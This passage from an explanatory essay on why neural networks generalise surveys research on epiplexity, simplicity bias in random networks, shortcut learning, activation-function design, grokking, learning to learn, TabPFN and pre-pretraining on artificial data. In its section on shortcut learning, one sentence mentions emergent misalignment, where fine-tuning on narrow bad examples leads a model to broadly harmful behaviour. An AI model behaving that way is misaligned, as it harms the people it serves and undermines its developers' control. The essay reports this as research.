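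*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) offers a counterexample from physics, the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. A few functions of a few variables each do not determine that path. The example is still consistent with the theorem, because Newton's law gives the pull on each body as a sum over pairs, and a simulation that advances in tiny steps therefore consists of small parts. But the number of steps grows with the length and precision of the forecast, and the theorem does not guarantee that there are few parts. A function can therefore be compositionally sparse and still be very hard to learn as a whole.

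### How people choose their problems

The structure in datasets may come from how problems are selected. People build a dataset when they expect the inputs to help predict the labels, and they tend to drop a problem when every method fails on it. Even if most possible questions were as hopeless as predicting fair lottery draws from the weather, the ones that people kept working on would look tractable. OpenML and CIFAR went through this selection, so the compression results probably overstate how much structure an arbitrary question would have.

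Evolution may have made a similar selection. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) notes that the function a network has to learn depends on the task as well as the input. Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on local features such as ears and fur, but whether it has an even number of dark pixels can change with any single pixel. The paper therefore suggests that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution, not that physics makes every question about the physical world local. A related conjecture, quoted in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, is that the wiring of the human cortex imposes compositionality and that language reflects it.

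Selection can't create structure, so physics or something else must supply the tractable problems. Selection also gives us reason to expect structure only in the problems that people have already chosen. If people give an AI system a question because every human approach has failed, they have less reason to expect a pattern that a learner can find.

The explanations also differ in how far they account for transfer. Physics gives some domains common content. Two collections of photographs, for instance, share the behaviour of light and the way near objects hide far ones. Compositional sparsity gives domains only a common form. Selection by human ability falls in between, since problems that people can solve may share the features that make them easy for human brains.

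### A short program that no learner can predict

So far, structure has meant a short description, but some data with very short descriptions are unlearnable in practice. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a much longer string. By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, none can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

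A pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output. The Kolmogorov complexity of that output may be only a few thousand bits, enough for the seed and the generator's code, so by that measure it is extremely simple. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would eventually predict it almost perfectly, because it can consider all 2^256 (about 10^77) seeds. A real learner can't do that, so the output looks like noise to it. The generator is also compositionally sparse, since a computer runs it efficiently.

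Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore measure structure relative to a learner's computing power. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to data within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

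- epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the limited learner can extract
- time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what remains unpredictable to it

Label compression makes the same division between the bits for the model and the bits for its errors. Finzi and colleagues keep the two separate instead of adding them as compression does. The table shows why the separation matters for strings of n bits.

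| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated | Tiny | Tiny | Tiny |
| Coin tosses | About n | About n | Tiny |
| Pseudorandom output from a k-bit seed | At most about k | Almost n | Tiny |

Finzi and colleagues prove the claim in the last row for all polynomial-time learners, not only neural networks. Data have high epiplexity only if a learner needs a long program to predict them well.

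That program can be much longer than the one that generated the data. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights. With unlimited time, a short program could search every line of play and choose perfect moves. A player with limited time has to learn openings, tactics and the values of the pieces.

Different domains obey the same physical laws, but that doesn't ensure that they share much of what a learner has to learn. I think this is the main weakness in the argument that shared physics lets a learner transfer knowledge between domains. Lin and colleagues observe that the standard model of particle physics, with 32 parameters, determines the probability of every possible image of a galaxy. But no real learner can recognise galaxies by simulating particles. It has to learn about spiral arms and dust, which are of little use for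 recognising cats.

### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. The simplest estimate takes the model's loss on each example when the example first came up in training, subtracts the final model's loss on it, and adds up the differences. On a graph of loss during training, this is the area between the curve and the final loss.

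Suppose a model trains on a million tokens. On coin tosses, its loss never falls, so the area between its loss curve and its final loss is zero. On a trivial pattern, the loss might fall steadily from 5 bits per token to 0 over the first thousand tokens, for an area of about 2,500 bits. On richer data, it might fall steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over all million tokens, for an area of a million bits. The model has learned far more from the richer data than from the trivial pattern, even though its final loss is higher.

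This estimate is rough. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result may not be an upper bound, and the program it implies may not run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, which counts the bits needed to guide a student network through training on samples from a teacher network. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

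A comparison using the more rigorous method covered 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with models of up to 160 million weights. Text had the most epiplexity, then chess, then images. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as the exact shade of each pixel, was randomness that the model could not predict.

For larger datasets, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited computing power, the rough estimate for D tokens becomes

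S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β describes how quickly the loss falls with more data and D₀ is a constant for each type of data. For a trillion tokens, their constants give these limits:

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 GB | 333 GB |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.6 GB | 416 GB |
| Images as 32 × 32 grids of learned codes | 1.7 GB | 600 GB |

In the last row, replacing pixels with learned codes for image patches nearly triples the estimate, probably because the model can then concentrate on larger features. A trillion tokens also cover different amounts of material in each row. The numbers show that these models extract less from images in these formats, not that the visual world has less structure than language.

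### Does more structure mean more transfer?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that high epiplexity helps explain why training on text has proved useful for tasks as distant as robot control and forecasting, while training on images has not helped as broadly. The idea is that a model that has learned more structure has more parts to reuse. Text does rank above images in epiplexity, but it also differs from them in many other ways, such as covering nearly every subject people care about.

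Their chess experiment is better controlled, because only the order of the data changed. One group of models saw the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another saw the final position followed by the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and this order gave both a higher final loss and higher epiplexity. The researchers then fine-tuned models from both groups on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. The two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Their pretraining had apparently taught them more about the board.

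This agrees with the researchers' caveat that higher epiplexity "does not guarantee better generalization to any specific task". Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, regardless of what that structure is about, so a model could learn gigabytes of structure from chess games and still know nothing about contract law.

In August 2026, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the link more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate model of 124 million weights on each of five sources: arXiv papers, GitHub code, web pages, PubMed papers and Wikipedia. Models trained on sources with higher epiplexity tended to have better average scores on seven language tests, with a correlation of 0.88. The overall magnitude of a model's weights had almost no correlation with its scores (0.01). With only five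 sources, the correlation of 0.88 is just at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

They then built EpiSelect, a method that uses epiplexity to choose data during training. It fits a curve to the loss on each source, predicts which source would add the most epiplexity if the model saw more of its tokens, and samples that source more often. They compared it with random sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources where the loss is falling quickly. Each model trained on 15 billion tokens from 30 sources, and the table gives average accuracy on ten tests.

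| Model size | Random sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gains are small. For the smaller model, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied, while for the larger one the half-point lead exceeds the variation across three training runs. On the Pile, an older collection, training only on its largest source of web pages worked better than selecting data with ADO.

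Su and colleagues also rewarded a generator for producing text that raised a learner's epiplexity. Training on this text raised the learner's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. However, text from a generator without this reward training raised it to 76.0, and Su and colleagues describe the differences between the versions as small compared with the variation between runs.

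EpiSelect fits a formula to training curves, with a weight for how much a token from one source lowers the loss on another. By the end of training, nearly all the largest weights were for a source's effect on itself. A few pairs of different sources also had strong links, though often one source helped the other much more than the reverse. These weights are indirect evidence, since they were not measured by removing a source and retraining, but they suggest that the structure useful for transfer is concentrated in particular pairs of domains, even when all the domains are text.

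## Do neural networks prefer the kind of structure the world has?

Regularities in the world help only a learner whose bias suits them. One way to find out a neural network's bias is to examine it before training, when its weights are random. Even then, the network computes some function from inputs to outputs. Researchers can draw new random weights many times and record the resulting functions to estimate how probable each function is before the network has seen any data. In practice, simple functions turn up exponentially more often than complex ones, whereas a network without a bias would produce every function with equal probability.

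### Why random settings give simple results

The Solomonoff prior favours simple outputs because coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive a similar result for many other systems that turn an input into an output. If the input is random, the probability of getting the output x has an approximate upper limit:

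P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually from a compression method. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. a controls how steeply the limit falls as K̃(x) rises, and is roughly log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the highest K̃ among them. b moves the whole limit up or down, and without further information the best guess is 0. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

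The reasoning resembles using a classifier as a compressor. Anyone who knows the system can list its outputs with their probabilities and give shorter codes to the more probable ones. An output with probability P then needs about −log₂ P bits, so one that occurs once in 1,000 draws needs about ten bits, plus the bits needed to describe the system. If the system has a short description, its probable outputs must therefore be simple.

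Dingle and colleagues list several conditions. The system must be nonlinear, it must be simple compared with its outputs, and it must have many possible outputs and far more possible inputs. It must also produce few pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs that compressors can't find. The bound held well in models of RNA folding, biological clocks, financial trading and plant growth. In the RNA model, half of all random sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. But a system built from a large table of random numbers strongly favoured some outputs without favouring simple ones.

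A neural network can be such a system, with the weights as its input and the resulting function as its output. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep networks and protein structures among the systems that show the bias.

The bound is only an upper limit, so some simple functions may also be improbable. And because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, a random draw may still usually give a complex function, even though each one is very improbable.

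### An experiment that weakens the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* to test whether it explains why networks do well on new inputs. They studied Boolean functions of seven variables, which give an answer of 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible combinations of seven 0s and 1s. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers measured each function's complexity by how well the string of its 128 answers, written in order, compressed.

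Their main network had ten layers of 40 units. Each unit passed its result through the tanh function, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1. They drew the starting weights from a bell curve and varied its width, σ_w, from 1 to 8. When the curve is narrow, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. When it is wide, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which is the chaotic regime. Increasing σ_w towards the chaotic regime weakens the simplicity bias without changing the network's design.

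Even a slight weakening can matter a lot. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). The table compares the chance of drawing a function with a complexity of 120 bits to the chance of drawing one with a complexity of 20 bits.

| Strength of the bias, α | Complexity 120 compared with complexity 20 |
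|---|---|
| 1 | Equally probable |
| 0.9 | About 1,000 times as probable |
| 0.5 | About 10^15 times as probable |
| 0 (no bias) | About 10^30 times as probable |

At σ_w = 1, the network came close to the first row. In 100 million random draws, the bias almost exactly cancelled the growth in the number of functions with complexity, so low and high complexities were about equally common. At σ_w = 8, nearly every draw gave a complex function. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, so even 100 million draws would almost never produce one of the simplest ones.

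The researchers then chose a target function, trained networks on its answers for 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned more complex ones.

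In another test, the researchers threw out every trained network whose function exceeded some limit on complexity. As they raised this limit above the target's complexity, the error of a random learner increased steadily, but the error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, because their bias already made complex functions unlikely.

The most informative test was a prediction of what trained networks would learn:

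P(K after training) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate, over all inputs, of the functions of complexity K that come closest to the target. The second factor, (1 − ε(K))^m, is the chance that a function with that error rate fits all m examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples, so more data rule out more of the functions that differ from the target. Multiplying the two factors gave a good match to the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks had learned, for targets of different complexity and training sets of different sizes, even though P(K) involves no data and the second factor involves no network.

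The evidence from real images is less direct because the problems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to calculate the second factor, so they could not repeat the full prediction. They trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Widening the distribution of starting weights again increased both the error on new images and the probability that an untrained network would compute a complex function.

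### What the referees disputed

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains a sharp disagreement about how much this small experiment can show. One referee called the network "extremely unrealistic" and suggested that the title should mention only ten-layer networks and seven Boolean variables. The researchers compared their approach to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet from which physicists have learned a great deal about real ones. Their network can represent all 2^128 functions, and it overfits badly when its bias is weak, so the puzzle of why networks usually don't overfit applies fully to this one. Calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results.

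These replies did not change the referee's mind. The researchers then added a test with 128 variables. An ordinary network did well on simple functions and badly on complex ones, while networks whose starting weights were slightly more spread out failed on both. The larger test resolves the complaint about seven variables, but it still uses artificial functions and provides little evidence about transformers trained on text.

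Another referee asked whether existing theory had already solved the problem. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, an older and better understood family of learners, and theorists can calculate how well a kernel method will do on a given task. The researchers replied that these calculations show whether a method's bias fits a task, but not why the two so often fit. They argued that explaining this requires comparing the functions a network learns with all those it could have learned. The referee accepted the reply and recommended publication. A third referee, who had supported the paper from the start, asked for statistical tests of the match between predicted and trained networks, and the researchers added them.

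### Tables, number sequences and untrained language models

Goldblum and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar bias in larger networks, though the language models they used are now several generations old. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature. They trained convolutional networks to predict the labels from these images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related. The networks still predicted the labels of new rows well, even though the arrangement of pixels in these images had no meaning.

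To explain this, the researchers used a generalization bound, which limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K_p(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(h) is the error rate of classifier h on new data from the same source, R̂(h) is its error rate on the n training examples, and K_p(h) is the length in bits of its shortest description in a code where no description is the beginning of another. The bound does not include the number of weights. If a classifier trained on 50,000 examples compresses to 12,000 bits, then with 99% confidence the two error rates differ by at most 29 percentage points. If it compresses to 1,200 bits, the limit falls to nine points.

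For the tables, the bound came close to the actual test errors, so short descriptions could account for most of the networks' success. However, the researchers used the same restricted training as in their label-compression tests, which forced the networks to be compressible. The result shows that training an image network under these restrictions can produce good, simple rules for tables, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training would do so.

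The same formula shows that choosing among many models requires little data. Suppose someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples. If all the models have equal prior weight, ln(100 million) replaces K_p(h) × ln 2, and the validation and test errors differ by at most 2.4 percentage points with 99% confidence. (Goldblum and colleagues print 3.4%, which results from leaving out the 2 in the denominator.) A system that automatically tries many learners and keeps the best one can therefore be a good general learner itself.

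They also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16, by mixing their outputs and penalizing reliance on the large one. The table gives accuracy on two smaller datasets and on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

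The combination matched the better network on two datasets and came within about three points of it on the third. So a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle both small and large datasets, at least among these three.

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i increases from 0. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text full of simple sequences, so this preference could have come from the data.

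The researchers therefore tested an earlier model, GPT-2, with untrained, random weights. It too produced the simplest ten-symbol sequences far more often than chance would. They also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each model, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
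| Coin tosses | 98.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 98.0 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.4 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.3 |

Untrained GPT-2 differs from coin tosses by less than half a symbol, though the difference is highly statistically significant because the samples are so large. If the bias had cancelled the growth in the number of sequences, as it did for Boolean functions at σ_w = 1, the mean would have been about 50. By this measure, untrained GPT-2 has a real but weak simplicity bias, and most of the trained model's bias came from training on text.

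### Simple rules that fail later

A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. A rule based on colour is simple and nearly always right, but it mistakes polar bears for swans. A rule based on shape is more complex but also classifies polar bears correctly.

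They tested this preference with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph. Every image in one class had a 0 above a car, and every image in the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers swapped the digits at random between images, and the networks' performance fell to chance. When they swapped the vehicles instead, performance barely changed. The networks had learned nothing useful from the photographs, and they remained confident even when the two halves conflicted.

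In artificial data, the researchers could measure a feature's simplicity exactly by counting the straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the two classes. One feature needed only one piece, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the others needed several pieces and allowed 100% accuracy. The networks still relied only on the simple feature. Training several networks and combining their answers did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes.

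These datasets were deliberately extreme. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because it is hard to define a "feature" in real data. They define simplicity bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples may be more complex for the model than another's.

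This failure is called shortcut learning. It is consistent with the claim that networks find structure, since the link between digits and vehicles was perfectly regular in the training data but did not hold elsewhere. Simplicity may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

### Tasks that need a different bias

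Sometimes the simplicity bias hurts even when new data come from the same source as the training data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) traced this problem to the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers used a program to design new activation functions for particular tasks. The program repeatedly trained a network from scratch with a fixed activation function, then adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

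The new activation functions barely improved image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended with a curve much like GeLU, a smooth variant that many networks already use. The usual bias suits image classification tasks well, perhaps because researchers spent years refining their network designs on them.

The results changed when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. New activation functions then clearly improved performance, and more complex trained models tended to be more accurate. On 16 real tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which make a series of yes-or-no splits, and the new functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and ReLU worked quite well on some.

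This result is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' success on tables because the two experiments used different standards. A network can do much better than chance on a table and still lose to a learner whose bias suits that table better, so one bias can be good enough for many domains without being the best for each.

The experiments also use different measures of complexity. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total movement of 1, and one that switches between 0 and 1 a hundred times has a total movement of 100, but a very short program can produce either. The usual networks are therefore biased towards smooth functions, which is not the same as a bias towards short programs.

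Arithmetic with remainders shows the difference. A short program can compute the remainder of x + y after division by 27, but the remainder jumps from 26 to 0 whenever the sum reaches a multiple of 27. Networks often "grok" such tasks, memorising the training examples long before they do well on new ones. With activation functions designed for the task, a network learned about ten times as fast as with ReLU, and the delay essentially disappeared. These functions resembled sine waves, which repeat as remainders do.

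Some of these biases, which are properties of the learner rather than knowledge in a trained model, also helped on tasks other than the one they came from. Across 22 arithmetic tasks, ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy. Networks whose activation function was designed for a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and those whose activation function was designed for all the tasks together reached 61.5%.

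### Does the bias come from the architecture or the training?

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias comes from a network's architecture (its design) or from the optimizer, the method that adjusts its weights. The standard optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly nudges the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as a tendency of SGD and similar methods. Networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple functions first and more complex ones later, which is one reason to suspect the optimizer.

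Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mostly to the architecture. They point out that networks also generalise well when each step uses all the training data, which removes the randomness of SGD, and even when training uses no gradients. In their view, a good architecture makes rules that generalise take up more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search is likely to find one.

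Mingard and colleagues' prediction supports this view because it matches the results of training without modeling SGD. It uses only the probability of each complexity under random weights and the effect of the data. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that SGD reaches a given function about as often as drawing random weights until they fit the data does. The match is approximate, and Mingard and colleagues expect the optimizer to explain much of the further improvement in large models such as GPT-4.

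Teney and colleagues tested the architecture's role directly with images that joined a digit to a photograph. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function alone could shift the network towards the photograph. But with enough training, the network relied mainly on the digit again, so the course of training also mattered.

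The two sides partly explain different things. Architecture largely determines which functions are common among all possible weights, and the optimizer determines which of them training can reach. The difference matters for a function that relies on a pseudorandom generator encoded in the weights. Randomly sampling weights would eventually produce it, but SGD would probably never find it, because a nearly correct generator predicts no better than a wrong one. For large language models, the training data may matter more than either architecture or optimizer, as the contrast between trained and untrained GPT-2 suggests.

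### Does training find programs?

Some researchers go further and argue that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits some examples. On this view, training finds compact procedures made of small, reusable parts. This would explain why a network that can memorise random labels still learns rules that generalise when the labels are real. The network has to memorise random labels because no short program produces them, but real labels do have one, which training would find.

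The best evidence comes from looking inside networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It then scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. All the terms reach their maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and for wrong answers they largely cancel out. The training data contained only sums and answers, and no trigonometry. Chris Olah and colleagues had found parts of a similar kind in an image network in 2020. Its car detector combined detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and many different objects shared the same detectors for edges and curves.

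Such clear cases are rare, and most of what happens inside large networks remains unexplained. The arithmetic network was also trained with a penalty on large weights, which helped move it from memorising towards the compact method. The thesis also lacks a definition of a program in terms of weights. A list of all the answers and the method with angles compute the same function, so knowing the function isn't enough to tell which program a network has learned. Weights also vary continuously, with no obvious point at which one program becomes another.

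*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves part of what the thesis requires. The paper defines a small programming language and shows how to convert its programs into neural networks with short descriptions. If a short program generated the data, the network with the shortest description that fits all the examples will probably do well on new ones. When the task is to decide whether numbers up to N are prime, this network's error rate after n examples is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. About 8% of the numbers up to a million are prime, so always answering "not prime" is already 92% accurate. The bound guarantees much better accuracy only with far more than (ln N)² examples, or about 190, ignoring a constant factor that could be large.

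The theorem assumes that someone has found the shortest network and gives no method for finding it. Known general methods of searching for the shortest program take exponential time. SGD is fast, but nobody has shown that it finds short programs in general, or explained how it could do so by taking small local steps.

Even a complete account of the search would explain only half of deep learning's success, because the learner needs a bias toward simple solutions and the tasks need to have such solutions. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the weakly biased networks did badly on simple targets, and the strongly biased ones did badly on very complex targets. The learner's bias must also favor the kind of simplicity that the tasks have. For example, a short program can compute remainders, but ReLU networks learn to compute them slowly.

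## Can training on artificial data help with real problems?

GPT-2 got most of its simplicity bias from training on text. But text contains vocabulary and facts as well as structure, so it is hard to tell which of these helps with a later task. Artificial data allow a cleaner test because researchers control what they contain. For example, if training on bracket puzzles makes a model learn English faster, prior knowledge of English can't explain the improvement.

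### When practice on some tasks helps with new ones

Baxter's theory of related tasks, from the 1990s, gives conditions under which training on artificial data should help with real problems. The learner receives examples of each of several tasks from one environment and looks for a set of rules that contains a good one for every task. In handwriting recognition, recognizing an A and recognizing a B are separate tasks, but straightening and centring the image helps with both.

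Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, applies the theory to a neural network with two parts. All the tasks share the first part, which turns the input into a set of useful features called a representation. Each task also has its own output part. If the shared part has W_R weights and each output part has W_O, then training has to settle W_R + nW_O weights using nm examples. Suppose the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of weights. Dividing by n gives the number needed per task:

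m ∝ W_O + W_R/n

Baxter's proof is more rigorous but gives the same form, a + b/n. Here a is roughly the number of examples a task would need if the shared part were already right, and b is the number of extra examples needed to learn the shared part. The table shows the result for a = 100 and b = 10,000.

| Tasks, n | Examples per task | Total | Total if each task is learned alone |
|---|---|---|---|
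| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

With 100 tasks, each needs about a fiftieth as many examples as it would alone. The reduction is this large only because the shared part takes far more examples to learn than the part specific to each task. If a were 10,000 and b were 100, each of the 100 tasks would need 10,001 examples instead of 10,100. In general, learning n tasks together reduces the examples per task by a factor between 1 and n.

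Baxter tested this on a small network that reads ten binary digits, between one and four of which are 1s. In every task, the right answer depends only on the number of 1s, so the tasks can share the part of the network that represents this count. After training on one task with 131 examples, the network answered correctly for every possible input, but its shared part did not distinguish between inputs with two, three and four 1s because that task did not require it to. After training on 13 tasks with 31 examples each, the shared part separated all four counts cleanly.

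Once the shared part is good enough, a new task needs only about *a* examples, or 100 in the table's case. But learning the shared part that well takes many tasks as well as many examples. Baxter shows that the number of tasks needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to *b*, so here it would be on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. In one experiment, Baxter and Bartlett used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of how similar two images are, and the measure then worked for recognising 2,600 other characters.

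The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, so learning to recognize thousands of characters guarantees nothing about speech recognition. The theory also still requires a starting assumption, which Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, relates to Hume's problem of induction. The learner can choose only among the biases its designers made available, and if the environment has no small set of useful features, whatever features it finds will be poor. The designers still benefit, because they can assume that good shared features exist without knowing what they are.

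For artificial data, the theory therefore promises something only when the real problems could plausibly have come from the artificial environment.

### Invented tables and real predictions

One way to meet that condition is to invent an environment broad enough to resemble the real tasks. Noah Hollmann and colleagues did this for tables of data in a model called TabPFN, which they described in *Nature* in January 2025. A typical table has a row for each patient, columns of measurements, and one column to predict, such as a diagnosis. TabPFN's training data contained no real tables. For each training task, a program went through three steps:

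1. It drew a random network of causes and effects, in which some quantities depend on others through randomly chosen formulas, with some noise.
2. It generated rows of data from this network, and chose some of the quantities as visible columns and one as the label.
3. It hid the labels of some rows, and a transformer had to predict them from the remaining rows.

TabPFN was trained on more than 100 million artificial tables, and its weights were then fixed. Given a real table in which some rows lack labels, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Its training makes it approximate an ideal reasoner whose prior is defined by the program that generated the tables. That prior favours simple networks of causes, much as the Solomonoff prior favours short programs.

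TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, extended the range to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

Baxter's theorem does not cover these results, because the real tables did not come from the program that generated the artificial ones. TabPFN's success is evidence that its designers guessed well about what real tables are like. It also helped that the artificial tables have the same form as real ones, so the model is used for the same task it was trained on. In a 2025 follow-up study, further training on a small collection of real tables still improved TabPFN's predictions on other real tables.

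### Brackets and cellular automata

Pre-pretraining is a short stage of training on artificial, non-language data before ordinary pretraining on text. It is a much harder test of artificial data because the data contain no words or facts and clearly come from a different distribution than English. Any benefit must come from structure the data share with language, or from a side effect that training on any data would have.

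Michael Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used bracket languages. In a language called k-Dyck, there are k types of bracket, and every bracket that opens must later close. With two types, ( [ ] [ ] ) is a valid string. In the version that worked best, k-Shuffle Dyck, pairs of different types may also cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, describe the generator, which uses 128 types of bracket:

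1. At each position, it opens a new bracket with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it closes one.
2. To close one, it picks at random among the types that are currently open.
3. If nothing is open, it must open a bracket, and if 16 are open, it must close one.

Suppose the string so far is ( [ (. The two open types are round and square, so the next symbol is ) or ], each with probability 0.25, or a new opening bracket with probability 0.5. If all types of new bracket are equally likely, an ideal predictor needs an average of 5 bits to encode this symbol. A predictor that treated all 256 symbols as equally likely would need 8. To save those three bits, a model has to track which brackets are still open, however many symbols have come in between. Predicting language requires something similar. For example, the verb in "the keys to the old cabinet are" has to agree with "keys", five words earlier.

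Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a different source of artificial data. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. In a neural cellular automaton (NCA), a small neural network supplies the rule. Lee and colleagues generated each training sequence as follows:

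1. They filled a 12 × 12 grid with cells of ten colours at random.
2. They drew random weights for a small network that reads a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next colour. Nobody trained this network. Its random weights were the rule.
3. They applied the rule to every cell at once, over and over, and recorded each grid.
4. They compressed the record with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size. This removed rules that quickly settle into something trivial.
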